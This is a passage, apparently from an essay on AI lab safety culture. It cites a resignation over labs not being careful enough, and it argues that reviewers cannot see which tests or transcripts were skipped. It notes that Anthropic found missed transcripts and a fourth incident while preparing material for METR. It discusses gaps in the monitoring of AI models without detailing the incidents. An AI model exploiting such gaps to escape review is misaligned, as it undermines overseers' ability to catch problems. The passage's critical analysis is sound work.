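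A reviewer who sees only a report relies on the people who wrote it. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. He was criticizing the companies' culture more than any particular number. But that kind of culture affects which tests people run and which transcripts they read, and a reviewer can't see either in the finished text. Anthropic found the set of transcripts that its first scan had missed, and with it the fourth incident, while gathering material to send to METR.
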